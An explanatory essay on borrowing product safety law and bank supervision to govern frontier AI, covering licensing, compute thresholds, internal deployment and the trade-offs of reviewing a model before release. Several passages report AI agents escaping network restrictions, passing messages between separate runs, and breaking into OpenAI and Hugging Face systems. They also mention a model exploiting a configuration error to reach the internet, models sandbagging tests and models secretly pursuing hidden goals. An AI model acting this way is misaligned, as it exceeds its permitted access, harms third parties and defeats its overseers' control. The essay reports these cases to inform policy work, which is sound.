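# Lessons from product safety law and financial supervision for governing frontier AI

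## How product regulators and financial supervisors differ

Governments have long used product safety law and financial supervision to control dangers that private companies create. A product safety regulator examines a product, such as a medicine or an aircraft design, and decides whether a company may sell it, whereas a financial supervisor watches a firm, such as a bank, for as long as it stays in business. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have drawn on both in proposals for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that companies build on them. These proposals include licences for models, inspectors based inside AI companies, outside audits of safety claims and compulsory insurance. Each of these measures has a long record in some other industry, including failures.

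### A product or a firm

To sell a new medicine in the United States, the company that developed it must run trials on patients at its own expense and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is an example of approval regulation, which bans the sale of a product until a government body has reviewed required tests and consented. After approval, the company must pass on reports of side effects to the FDA, which can require a new warning on the label or withdraw its consent.

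A bank needs approval once, to obtain its charter, but officials continue to monitor it for as long as it operates. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as officials having access to a company's non-public information without opening a formal investigation, and discretion over how to respond. Bank supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at every level, look at new products before launch and demand changes when they see a worrying pattern. They can begin with informal advice and escalate from there. Hsu compared regulation to a speed limit and supervision to safe driving in *Evolving Bank Supervision* (2024), a speech he gave as acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. A bank can follow every written rule and still grow in a way that will ruin it, just as a driver can stay under the speed limit and still drive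 dangerously.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives two reasons for regulating drug companies and banks differently. Once a pill has left the factory, there is usually nothing the company can do to make it more dangerous, whereas a bank provides its service continuously, and a breakdown in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, while financial products change quickly and vary from firm to firm, so a rule about one product soon becomes outdated. The paper likens frontier AI to banking in both respects.

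Real regimes mix product regulation and supervision in different proportions, so the contrast between them is slightly too simple. The FDA inspects factories as well as trial data because contamination can spoil a good drug during manufacture. Wills counts aviation, nuclear power and drug safety among the fields where supervision already operates.

A single bank can show how regulation, supervision, audit and certification differ. The rule that every bank must hold a minimum cushion of capital against losses is regulation. It is supervision when an examiner, an official who inspects the bank from the inside and reports to its supervisor, decides that its loans are worse than they look and tells it to hold more capital. An external audit examines a company's claims or controls against stated criteria, as when an accounting firm checks the bank's published figures against accounting standards.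 The firm reports what it found but cannot order the bank to do anything. Certification is a formal finding that a product or process meets a written standard, such as an information security standard for the bank's data centre, and its value depends on the quality of that standard.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, separates checks of compliance (does an AI company follow its own published safety policy?) from checks of adequacy (is the policy good enough?). It would eventually let private firms do some of the compliance checks, but would keep adequacy checks with the government permanently.

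Audits also differ in how much confidence their conclusions deserve, which depends on the auditor's access and effort. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues do not think anyone can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

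Across six fields in the United States, the mixture looks like this:

| Field | Overseer | Before sale or opening | Afterwards | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | FDA | Review of the company's trial data, then approval or refusal | Side-effect reports, factory inspections | Withdrawal of approval |
| Aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration | Certificates for the design, the production line and each aircraft | Defect and accident reports | Compulsory repairs, grounding |
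| Medical devices | FDA | Approval on trial data for the riskiest; many others need only resemble a device already on sale | Reports of injuries and malfunctions | Recall |
| Banks | Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Reserve, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Charter | Continuous examination, with access to internal records | Limits on business, removal of managers, closure |
| Brokers | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, under the Securities and Exchange Commission | Registration, examinations for staff | Inspections, trading data, customer complaints | Expulsion from the industry |
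| Company accounts | Accounting firms, under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Audited accounts before a public share sale | Yearly audit; the board inspects the auditors | Refusal of a clean opinion; a ban on the audit firm |

In several of these fields, the government delegates most of the checking to private bodies or to the regulated firm's own staff. An aircraft manufacturer's employees, for example, do much of the work of certifying a new design on the aviation agency's behalf. An industry-funded self-regulatory organisation polices brokers, writing and enforcing rules for its members under government oversight.

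### How developers make and release frontier AI

The most advanced models have no agreed legal definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that the terms used in American executive orders, European law and industry overlap but are not synonyms. Brundage and colleagues use a moving threshold, counting a general-purpose system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

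For a regulator, frontier AI models differ from ordinary software because they could contribute to mass death, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control. Lawmakers have tried to quantify the economic damage. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered harms that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

It is hard to say when an AI model is a finished product, because developers build it in stages and its abilities depend on more than its training. In pretraining, a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a body of writing close to the whole internet. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and completed tasks. Post-training took perhaps 10 to 20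 per cent of the computing budget in 2025, according to industry estimates that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, and many observers expected the share to rise. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as search tools, the controls of a computer or further copies of itself. Its abilities depend on those connections and on how much computing it can use for each question, since the same weights tend to do better with more.

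Staff test the model during development for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Outsiders sometimes test it too, and government institutes in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers fixed before release. How a developer responds to a bad result depends largely on its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on rules requiring companies to adopt and publish such policies. A developer can still publish a lax policy or loosen it later. ARI complained in July 2026 that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own commitments within two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI campaigns for binding federal standards,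 so it has an interest in making this argument.

Developers may use a model inside the company long before customers see it, to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. This is called internal deployment, and some models may never go beyond it because the developer considers them too dangerous to sell. Others are released gradually. Anthropic, for instance, first gave its Mythos model, which is strong at finding security flaws, to a handful of partners. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, but a company that publishes the weights lets anyone have a copy. Developers also keep changing models after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

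### Five questions for any borrowed mechanism

Whether a mechanism from drug approval or bank supervision would work on frontier AI depends mostly on the answers to five questions:

1. Can lawmakers define the thing they want to regulate?
2. Can anyone measure how dangerous it is?
3. Does harm wait for release?
4. Can anyone reverse the harm, or compensate for it?
5. Does the overseer know enough, and stand apart from the industry?

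Drugs and banks are easy for regulators to define, because a drug application names a substance, a dose and a disease, and a bank has a charter. For AI, the usual legal test is the amount of computing used in training, which can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. AI activities are also hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit, given that developers already use coding agents to improve their training software.

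Regulators may also be unable to tell what a model can do, even when they know exactly which model they are examining. Drug trials count recoveries and deaths, and bank examiners can at least start from ratios of capital to assets. By contrast, AI researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive and what test result should cause alarm. A model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, when dangerous ones would first appear. A capable model might also score low on purpose.

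Approval before sale assumes that an unsold product hurts nobody, which is true of pills in a warehouse but was not true of AI in the summer of 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarises what a UN-mandated scientific panel found about OpenAI's internal training and security tests between May and July. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools, got round network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that should have stayed separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An agency that waited for an application to release a product would have had nothing to review. This is the best evidence so far for putting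 overseers inside the firm, though they might not have understood the traffic in May any better than the engineers did.

Recalls and insurance deal with harm that has already happened. A manufacturer can replace a faulty part, and deposit insurance repays savers when a bank fails. But nobody can recall model weights once thieves or the public have copies, and no payment can compensate for a mass killing. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can block it beforehand. Insurance may be hard to arrange even for lesser harms. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new regulation, doubts that an insurance market can work until someone finds a way to price risks with so little history.

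Overseers of frontier AI will often find it hard to be both expert and independent, since the people who understand the models best mostly work for the companies that make them. Banking has less of this problem because its supervisors have had time to develop their own experts. An examiner at Hsu's agency could take more than five years to earn a commission, and the examiners in charge of large banks had on average 29 years' experience at the agency. No government has staff with comparable experience of frontier AI, and the companies pay far more than governments do. Wills therefore lists capture, the drift of an overseer towards serving the industry it oversees, among the main risks of supervising AI developers. Private checkers also have a conflict of interest. Lorica recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that gave top grades to their shaky mortgage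 securities.

An overseer can also be too close to politicians. The Associated Press reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). In August, the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but by 10 September it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

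### The position in December 2026

No US federal statute sets binding safety rules for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. California has gone further with SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, hope to see this approach done well elsewhere, and New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. US companies' commitments at the federal level are voluntary, including a promise by six companies, under the White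 House Accord of September, to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A federal review window for new models is also voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Yet CNBC reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve releases, but Hashim and colleagues regard the bill that would require a licence for each advanced model as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

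## Which models and companies fall under the rules

Every safety law needs a regulatory perimeter, the line between the products or firms it covers and those it does not. Product regulators and bank supervisors draw that line differently. Most AI laws so far base it on the amount of computing used to train a model and the revenue of the company that trained it. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest that the amount of training computing is already a poor guide to which models are most capable.

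### Intended use, charters and size

American law defines a drug largely by how its maker intends people to use it. The statute covers articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA infers intent mainly from labels and advertising. A company can sell fish oil as a food supplement without the FDA's approval, but if it sells the same oil as a treatment for heart disease, it is selling an unapproved drug. European product law relies more on the moment when a company first places a product on the European market.

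Intended use is a weak test for general-purpose AI, because a developer can truthfully say it intends no dangerous use and still sell a model that could help someone attack a power grid. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list other conditions that make drugs easy to regulate. The regulated unit is a molecule, and its developer must register it with the FDA as an "investigational new drug" before studying it in people. The firms are easy to identify, partly because development is expensive and partly because anyone who wants a patent must identify themselves. Selling a new medicine in secret is difficult, since insurers pay only for listed products from recognised providers. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits these conditions badly, because the product is hard to define and several companies may share in developing and using it.

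Banks enter the perimeter when they obtain a charter, and the rules become stricter with size and with the damage that a failure would do to others. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together central banks and supervisors from the major economies, publishes a method for identifying global systemically important banks, whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. The version that it revised in 2018 has five equally weighted categories:

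- size
- connections to other financial firms
- services, such as payments, for which customers would struggle to find a substitute
- complexity
- activity across borders

In each category, supervisors work out the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. They then average the five shares and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose that a bank has shares of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 per cent:

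(3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 1.8 per cent = 180 basis points

Designation starts at 130 basis points, so this bank is on the list. It falls in the lowest band and must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. To get off the list, it would have to cut the sum of its five shares from 9 per cent to below 6.5 per cent. Some banks have lowered their scores by shrinking briefly at the end of the year, when supervisors measure them, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Supervisors can also use their judgement to designate a bank that scores below the threshold.

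A simple size threshold can miss a dangerous bank. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold at which stricter rules automatically apply to American banks, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, and the government considered the failure so dangerous to other banks that it guaranteed all of SVB's deposits.

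### Computation and revenue thresholds

Computing power seemed a sensible basis for AI thresholds when most progress came from bigger training runs. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that, for a given type of model, the amount of computing used in training was strongly correlated with ability and fairly easy to define and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold would automatically spare small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could anticipate a powerful model by watching which companies were acquiring the chips, and could roughly predict its abilities.

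California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that trains one has some duties, such as publishing a report with each new frontier model. If the company's revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois has passed a similar law, which also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

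The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. The Act has no revenue test for this class.

These thresholds are fixed amounts, so someone has to keep them up to date, whereas a bank's score is a share of a total that grows with the industry. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Commission can amend the European threshold itself, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The Center expects the legal definitions to diverge further and wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's testing centre write a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

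According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Another commenter replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

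Under California's definition, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models, so Anthropic does not have to file a report with the state when it releases one of them. Anthropic itself is still covered if it has trained even one model above the 10²⁶ threshold. A competitor that kept every model below that threshold would not be covered, regardless of its revenue or its models' capabilities. The European threshold probably still covers most Claude models, although backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases it used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

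Lowering the American threshold would bring in more companies than lawmakers may want. In October, a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later said that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and that the costs could give the best-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's figures weaken the comparison, since most Claude models use less than ten times the proposed threshold and may even fall below it. The concern about start-ups remains, because computing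 keeps getting cheaper and each year more companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations.

It is also unclear what a computation threshold should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer must include the computing that generated artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. If a covered model discovers a better design, and the developer uses it to train a successor with much less computing, should the successor be covered too? Lawmakers could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and each answer would give companies a new way to stay just below the threshold.

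Other technical measures have similar problems. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit, since it ignores everything reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. The tests were not run under identical conditions, but a legal threshold based on loss could easily have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted the more capable o3.

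Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using dangerous abilities directly to decide which companies the rules cover. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules based on the company. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could use spending on computing instead. Officials without much technical knowledge could follow either measure, and it would need updating less often than a threshold based on models.

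The stronger part of their argument concerns risks that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal the algorithm behind a powerful system because the developer guarded it badly. A saboteur might get a job at the company because nobody checked their background, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a dangerous project. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a skilled autonomous agent with no special knowledge of biology, while a weaker one holds unpublished data on pathogens. Both could satisfy a rule about each model's properties, but a rule about the company could require it to keep them apart.

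Regulating the company also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it trains, stores or uses, and separately before a decision likely to increase the risk substantially. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how heavy the duties should be, describing a range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

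They also discuss hybrid laws, which cover a whole company once it trains one model above a computation threshold. SB 53 partly works this way. A hybrid can regulate a company's conduct as well as its models, but it still has the threshold's weakness, which looks more serious given Kaplan's figures.

One objection is that companies would avoid a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, using tools such as banking law's tests of common control. With perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier, an artificial split would also be easy to notice. This seems a good answer for well-known companies.

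Small companies with dangerous models are a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and that company-based rules would not be enough then. If only a few companies behind the frontier were building such models, a second set of company rules could cover them. If many were, governments might consider restricting who may possess the models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer, and recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. The comparison with banks is least helpful here, because a bank's share of world finance gives a rough idea of how much damage its failure could do, but a developer's budget does not limit the damage one of its models could cause.

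Rules for developers also have limited reach once a company publishes its model's weights. They can govern the decision to publish, including the tests beforehand, but afterwards anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, remove its safeguards or combine it with other software, and there may be no large company left to regulate. Some of these developers are also abroad, such as DeepSeek in China, which was among the first to copy the reasoning method that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. An American spending threshold would have done little to keep DeepSeek's models from American users.

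The 2008 financial crisis showed that risk can build up in firms that fall outside the rules. Before the crisis, investment banks, money market funds and structured investment vehicles borrowed for short periods and invested for longer ones, as banks do, but without bank charters or the same capital rules. When lenders withdrew their money, this "shadow banking" system suffered something like a bank run, and the US government had to support firms it had never supervised as banks. Congress responded in 2010 by creating a council that could bring nonbank financial firms under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated four firms, but by the end of 2018 it had released three of them and a court had overturned the designation of the other.

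If strict rules applied only to the biggest AI developers, dangerous work might move to firms that adapt other companies' models, or to contractors that supply training data and methods. A power to bring other companies under the rules would help only if officials could learn what those companies were doing and were willing to use that power.

How many companies a law should cover depends partly on what it requires of them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers this the right place to start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Requiring a low-risk company to disclose information does limited harm, but requiring it to get a licence could keep it out of the market. In November, California's governor recommended extending baseline safety standards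 to all AI companies in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Singer and colleagues still list the choice of which companies to cover among the main decisions California faces in implementing SB 53.

### Models that nobody has sold

If developers' duties begin only when a model is sold, the rules will miss some dangers even if they cover the right models and companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran the test, and California has since sued OpenAI over it. Lorica recounts that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards.

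In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to deploy their most advanced systems internally first. They see a commercial reason to keep some of these systems internal, since a developer that uses its best model to speed up its own research can extend its lead over competitors. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's computers than the version customers eventually get. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors.

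Other industries have rules that apply long before a sale. Stix and colleagues examined seven fields and gave most attention to pathogens and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm from these can spread quickly and be impossible to reverse. They also looked at experimental aircraft. The American rules differ in what triggers them:

| Activity | What triggers the rule | What the rule requires |
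|---|---|---|
| Work with the most dangerous pathogens | Possession, use or transfer | Registration with the government, security checks on staff, secure laboratories |
| Making a new industrial chemical | Manufacture for commercial use | Notice to the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days ahead, and a finding by the agency on the risk |
| Flying an experimental aircraft | Flight | A special certificate, with limits on where the aircraft may fly and whom it may carry |

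A laboratory must register a virus even if it never intends to sell it. The rule for chemicals is looser for research. A company can make small quantities for its own experiments without the usual notice if a qualified person supervises the work and the company warns staff about known risks. Experimental aircraft may fly before the Federal Aviation Administration approves the design for sale, since nobody could develop the design otherwise, but the agency keeps early flights away from crowded areas.

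Each of these rules could have a counterpart for AI. A rule on possession could apply to holding the weights of a highly capable model, a rule on manufacture to training one, and a rule on test flights to giving one access to outside networks or to the tools that train its successor. The rule on access may be the easiest to put into practice, because a company has to grant that access deliberately. But it would not have been enough in July, when agents got beyond the access their developer had meant to give them. Rules for dangerous pathogens require physical containment for the same reason, because a virus can escape without anyone deciding to release it.

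Some AI laws already apply to a company's internal use of its models. In a review of more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts, Stix and colleagues found that most uses of the word "deploy" could extend beyond public release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their safety frameworks and to send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. The EU's AI Act is less clear. Its duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. But under the same passage, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

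Stix and colleagues would have companies test a system for hidden goals before using it internally, restrict which staff can use it, and give governments a description of its abilities and safeguards. The Governor of California would go further and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state limit AI systems that design their own successors. Lorica thinks requiring an evaluation before a model helps build the next one is practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that the company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals for three to nine months of public use first. Customers do not have access to a laboratory's training systems, so their experience may reveal little about what a model would do with that access.

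## Government approval before release

Approval before sale is the strictest form of product regulation, and many proposals to license frontier models borrow from the American system for drugs.

### How a drug gets approved

A drug company first tests a promising molecule in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin.

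Human trials usually have three phases. Phase I gives the drug to a few dozen people, most of them healthy, to find out how the body handles it and what dose becomes toxic. In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for the first signs that it works. In Phase III, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, and compare the results. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter Phase I never reach the market.

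The law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug works. By convention, a trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would have had at most a 2.5 per cent chance of producing a result that good. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, which cuts the chance that a useless drug passes both by luck to at most 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. It often accepts one trial with supporting evidence, especially for rare or deadly diseases.

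The company then submits all its data, and FDA staff do their own analysis. They aim to decide within about ten months of accepting an ordinary application, or six for an urgent one. In difficult cases, the agency asks a committee of outside experts to debate the evidence in public and vote, but it does not have to follow their advice. In 2020, one committee voted on whether the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, showed that it worked, and none of the 11 members said yes. The FDA approved the drug the next year because it reduced protein deposits in the brain, and the manufacturer discontinued it in 2024.

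Finally, the FDA and the company agree on the wording of the label, which lists the approved uses, the doses and the risks found in the trials. The company may advertise the drug only for the approved uses, although doctors may prescribe it for others. If the FDA refuses approval, it explains what is missing, and the company can run more trials and try again.

### How two disasters shaped the law

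Until 1938, the federal government could act against most dangerous medicines only after they were on sale. In 1937, Massengill, a Tennessee company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Staff checked the medicine's taste, smell and appearance but not its toxicity, and it killed 105 people, 34 of them children. No law required a safety test. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

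Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object in time, normally within 60 days.

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 babies around the world. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. She initially worried about nerve damage in adults, and the evidence on birth defects emerged while the company seeking approval was still trying to answer her questions. Even so, that company had given American doctors more than two million tablets for loosely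 run trials.

In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, required the FDA's consent before a drug could be sold, and gave the agency more control over human trials. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of them for decades, and the manufacturers had had little reason to find out whether they worked.

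Carpenter and Ezell explain that a veto produces such knowledge because a company would normally launch a product on weaker evidence than the regulator wants, and the veto makes it run experiments it would otherwise skip. Most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments rather than the decision itself. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one.

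The regulator loses much of this leverage once it approves a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of the follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. A government that let developers release AI models before finishing the safety tests could expect many of those tests to remain unfinished.

### False approvals and false rejections

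A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. A stricter standard of evidence reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Bigger trials can reduce both, but patients wait longer for the results. Regulators also have a political reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug can testify before Congress, whereas people who die waiting for a good one rarely know it could have saved them.

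In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used American data on death and disability from 25 of the most lethal diseases to compare the harm of giving patients a useless drug, with its side effects, against the harm of withholding an effective one. For each disease, they calculated how high a chance of approving a useless drug regulators should accept to minimise the expected harm. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best limit was about 24 to 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the usual limit was too loose. The exact figures depend on assumptions such as how many of the drugs that enter trials work.

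Estimates of deaths from delay vary widely. Dale Gieringer calculated in 1985 that the FDA's delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while its greater caution than other countries' regulators saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. He published this in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes much of the FDA's power, and his figures cover a period when new drugs often reached Europe years before the United States.

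Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews produced benefits worth well over 100,000 years of life. They estimated that unsafe drugs approved in this period that later left the market caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. However, Carpenter and two co-authors found in the same year that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. Together, the studies suggest that hiring more reviewers is a safer way to speed up approval than pressing the existing ones to hurry.

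### How long should a review of an AI model last?

An example with invented numbers shows how the same trade-off would work for AI. Suppose that a new model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of $500 billion, and that each day of release brings $100 million in benefits. Without a review, the expected loss is:

0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion

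A 30-day review that catches 70 per cent of dangerous models prevents $7 billion in expected losses and costs $3 billion in delay, so society gains $4 billion. Extending the review to 90 days to catch 75 per cent prevents only another $0.5 billion in losses and costs another $6 billion in delay. The longer review therefore leaves society $1.5 billion worse off than no review. Even a 90-day review that caught every dangerous model would be worse than the 30-day one, because the extra 60 days would prevent only $3 billion in losses and cost $6 billion.

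Changing one assumption at a time can reverse these results:

| Change to the example | Net result of 30 days | Net result of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$4 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| The chance of danger is 0.5 per cent | −$1.25 billion | −$7.1 billion |
| The reviews catch 20 and 25 per cent of dangerous models | −$1 billion | −$6.5 billion |
| A dangerous release costs $10 trillion | +$137 billion | +$141 billion |
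| A day of delay costs $5 million | +$6.85 billion | +$7.05 billion |

Nobody can measure these inputs with any confidence. There are too few past releases to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. To know what share of dangerous models a review catches, officials would have to know how many it had missed. The loss from delay is also unclear, because most customers could keep using the previous model while they waited, and the benefit of the new one might be small or enormous.

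The example also leaves out false alarms. If the 30-day review wrongly kept 10 per cent of safe models off the market for a year, it would cost another $3.6 billion on average and wipe out most of the gain. The example assumes, too, that a model does no harm before release and that no competitor releases an equally dangerous one. The calculation still helps show what people disagree about. Someone who fears losses in the trillions and someone who thinks the danger is negligible can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions about a 90-day review.

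### Why AI fits drug approval badly

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has spent much of his career studying the FDA. He and Ezell list several reasons why copying drug approval for frontier AI could fail, though they take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval itself outweigh its drawbacks.

If frontier AI models needed government approval before release, regulators would struggle to say what they had approved, because customers can alter a model after the review, which they can't do with a pill. This also makes it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same substance, while an accident with one modified model may reveal little about another. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should be required earlier, for large training runs or even for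 operating the data centres.

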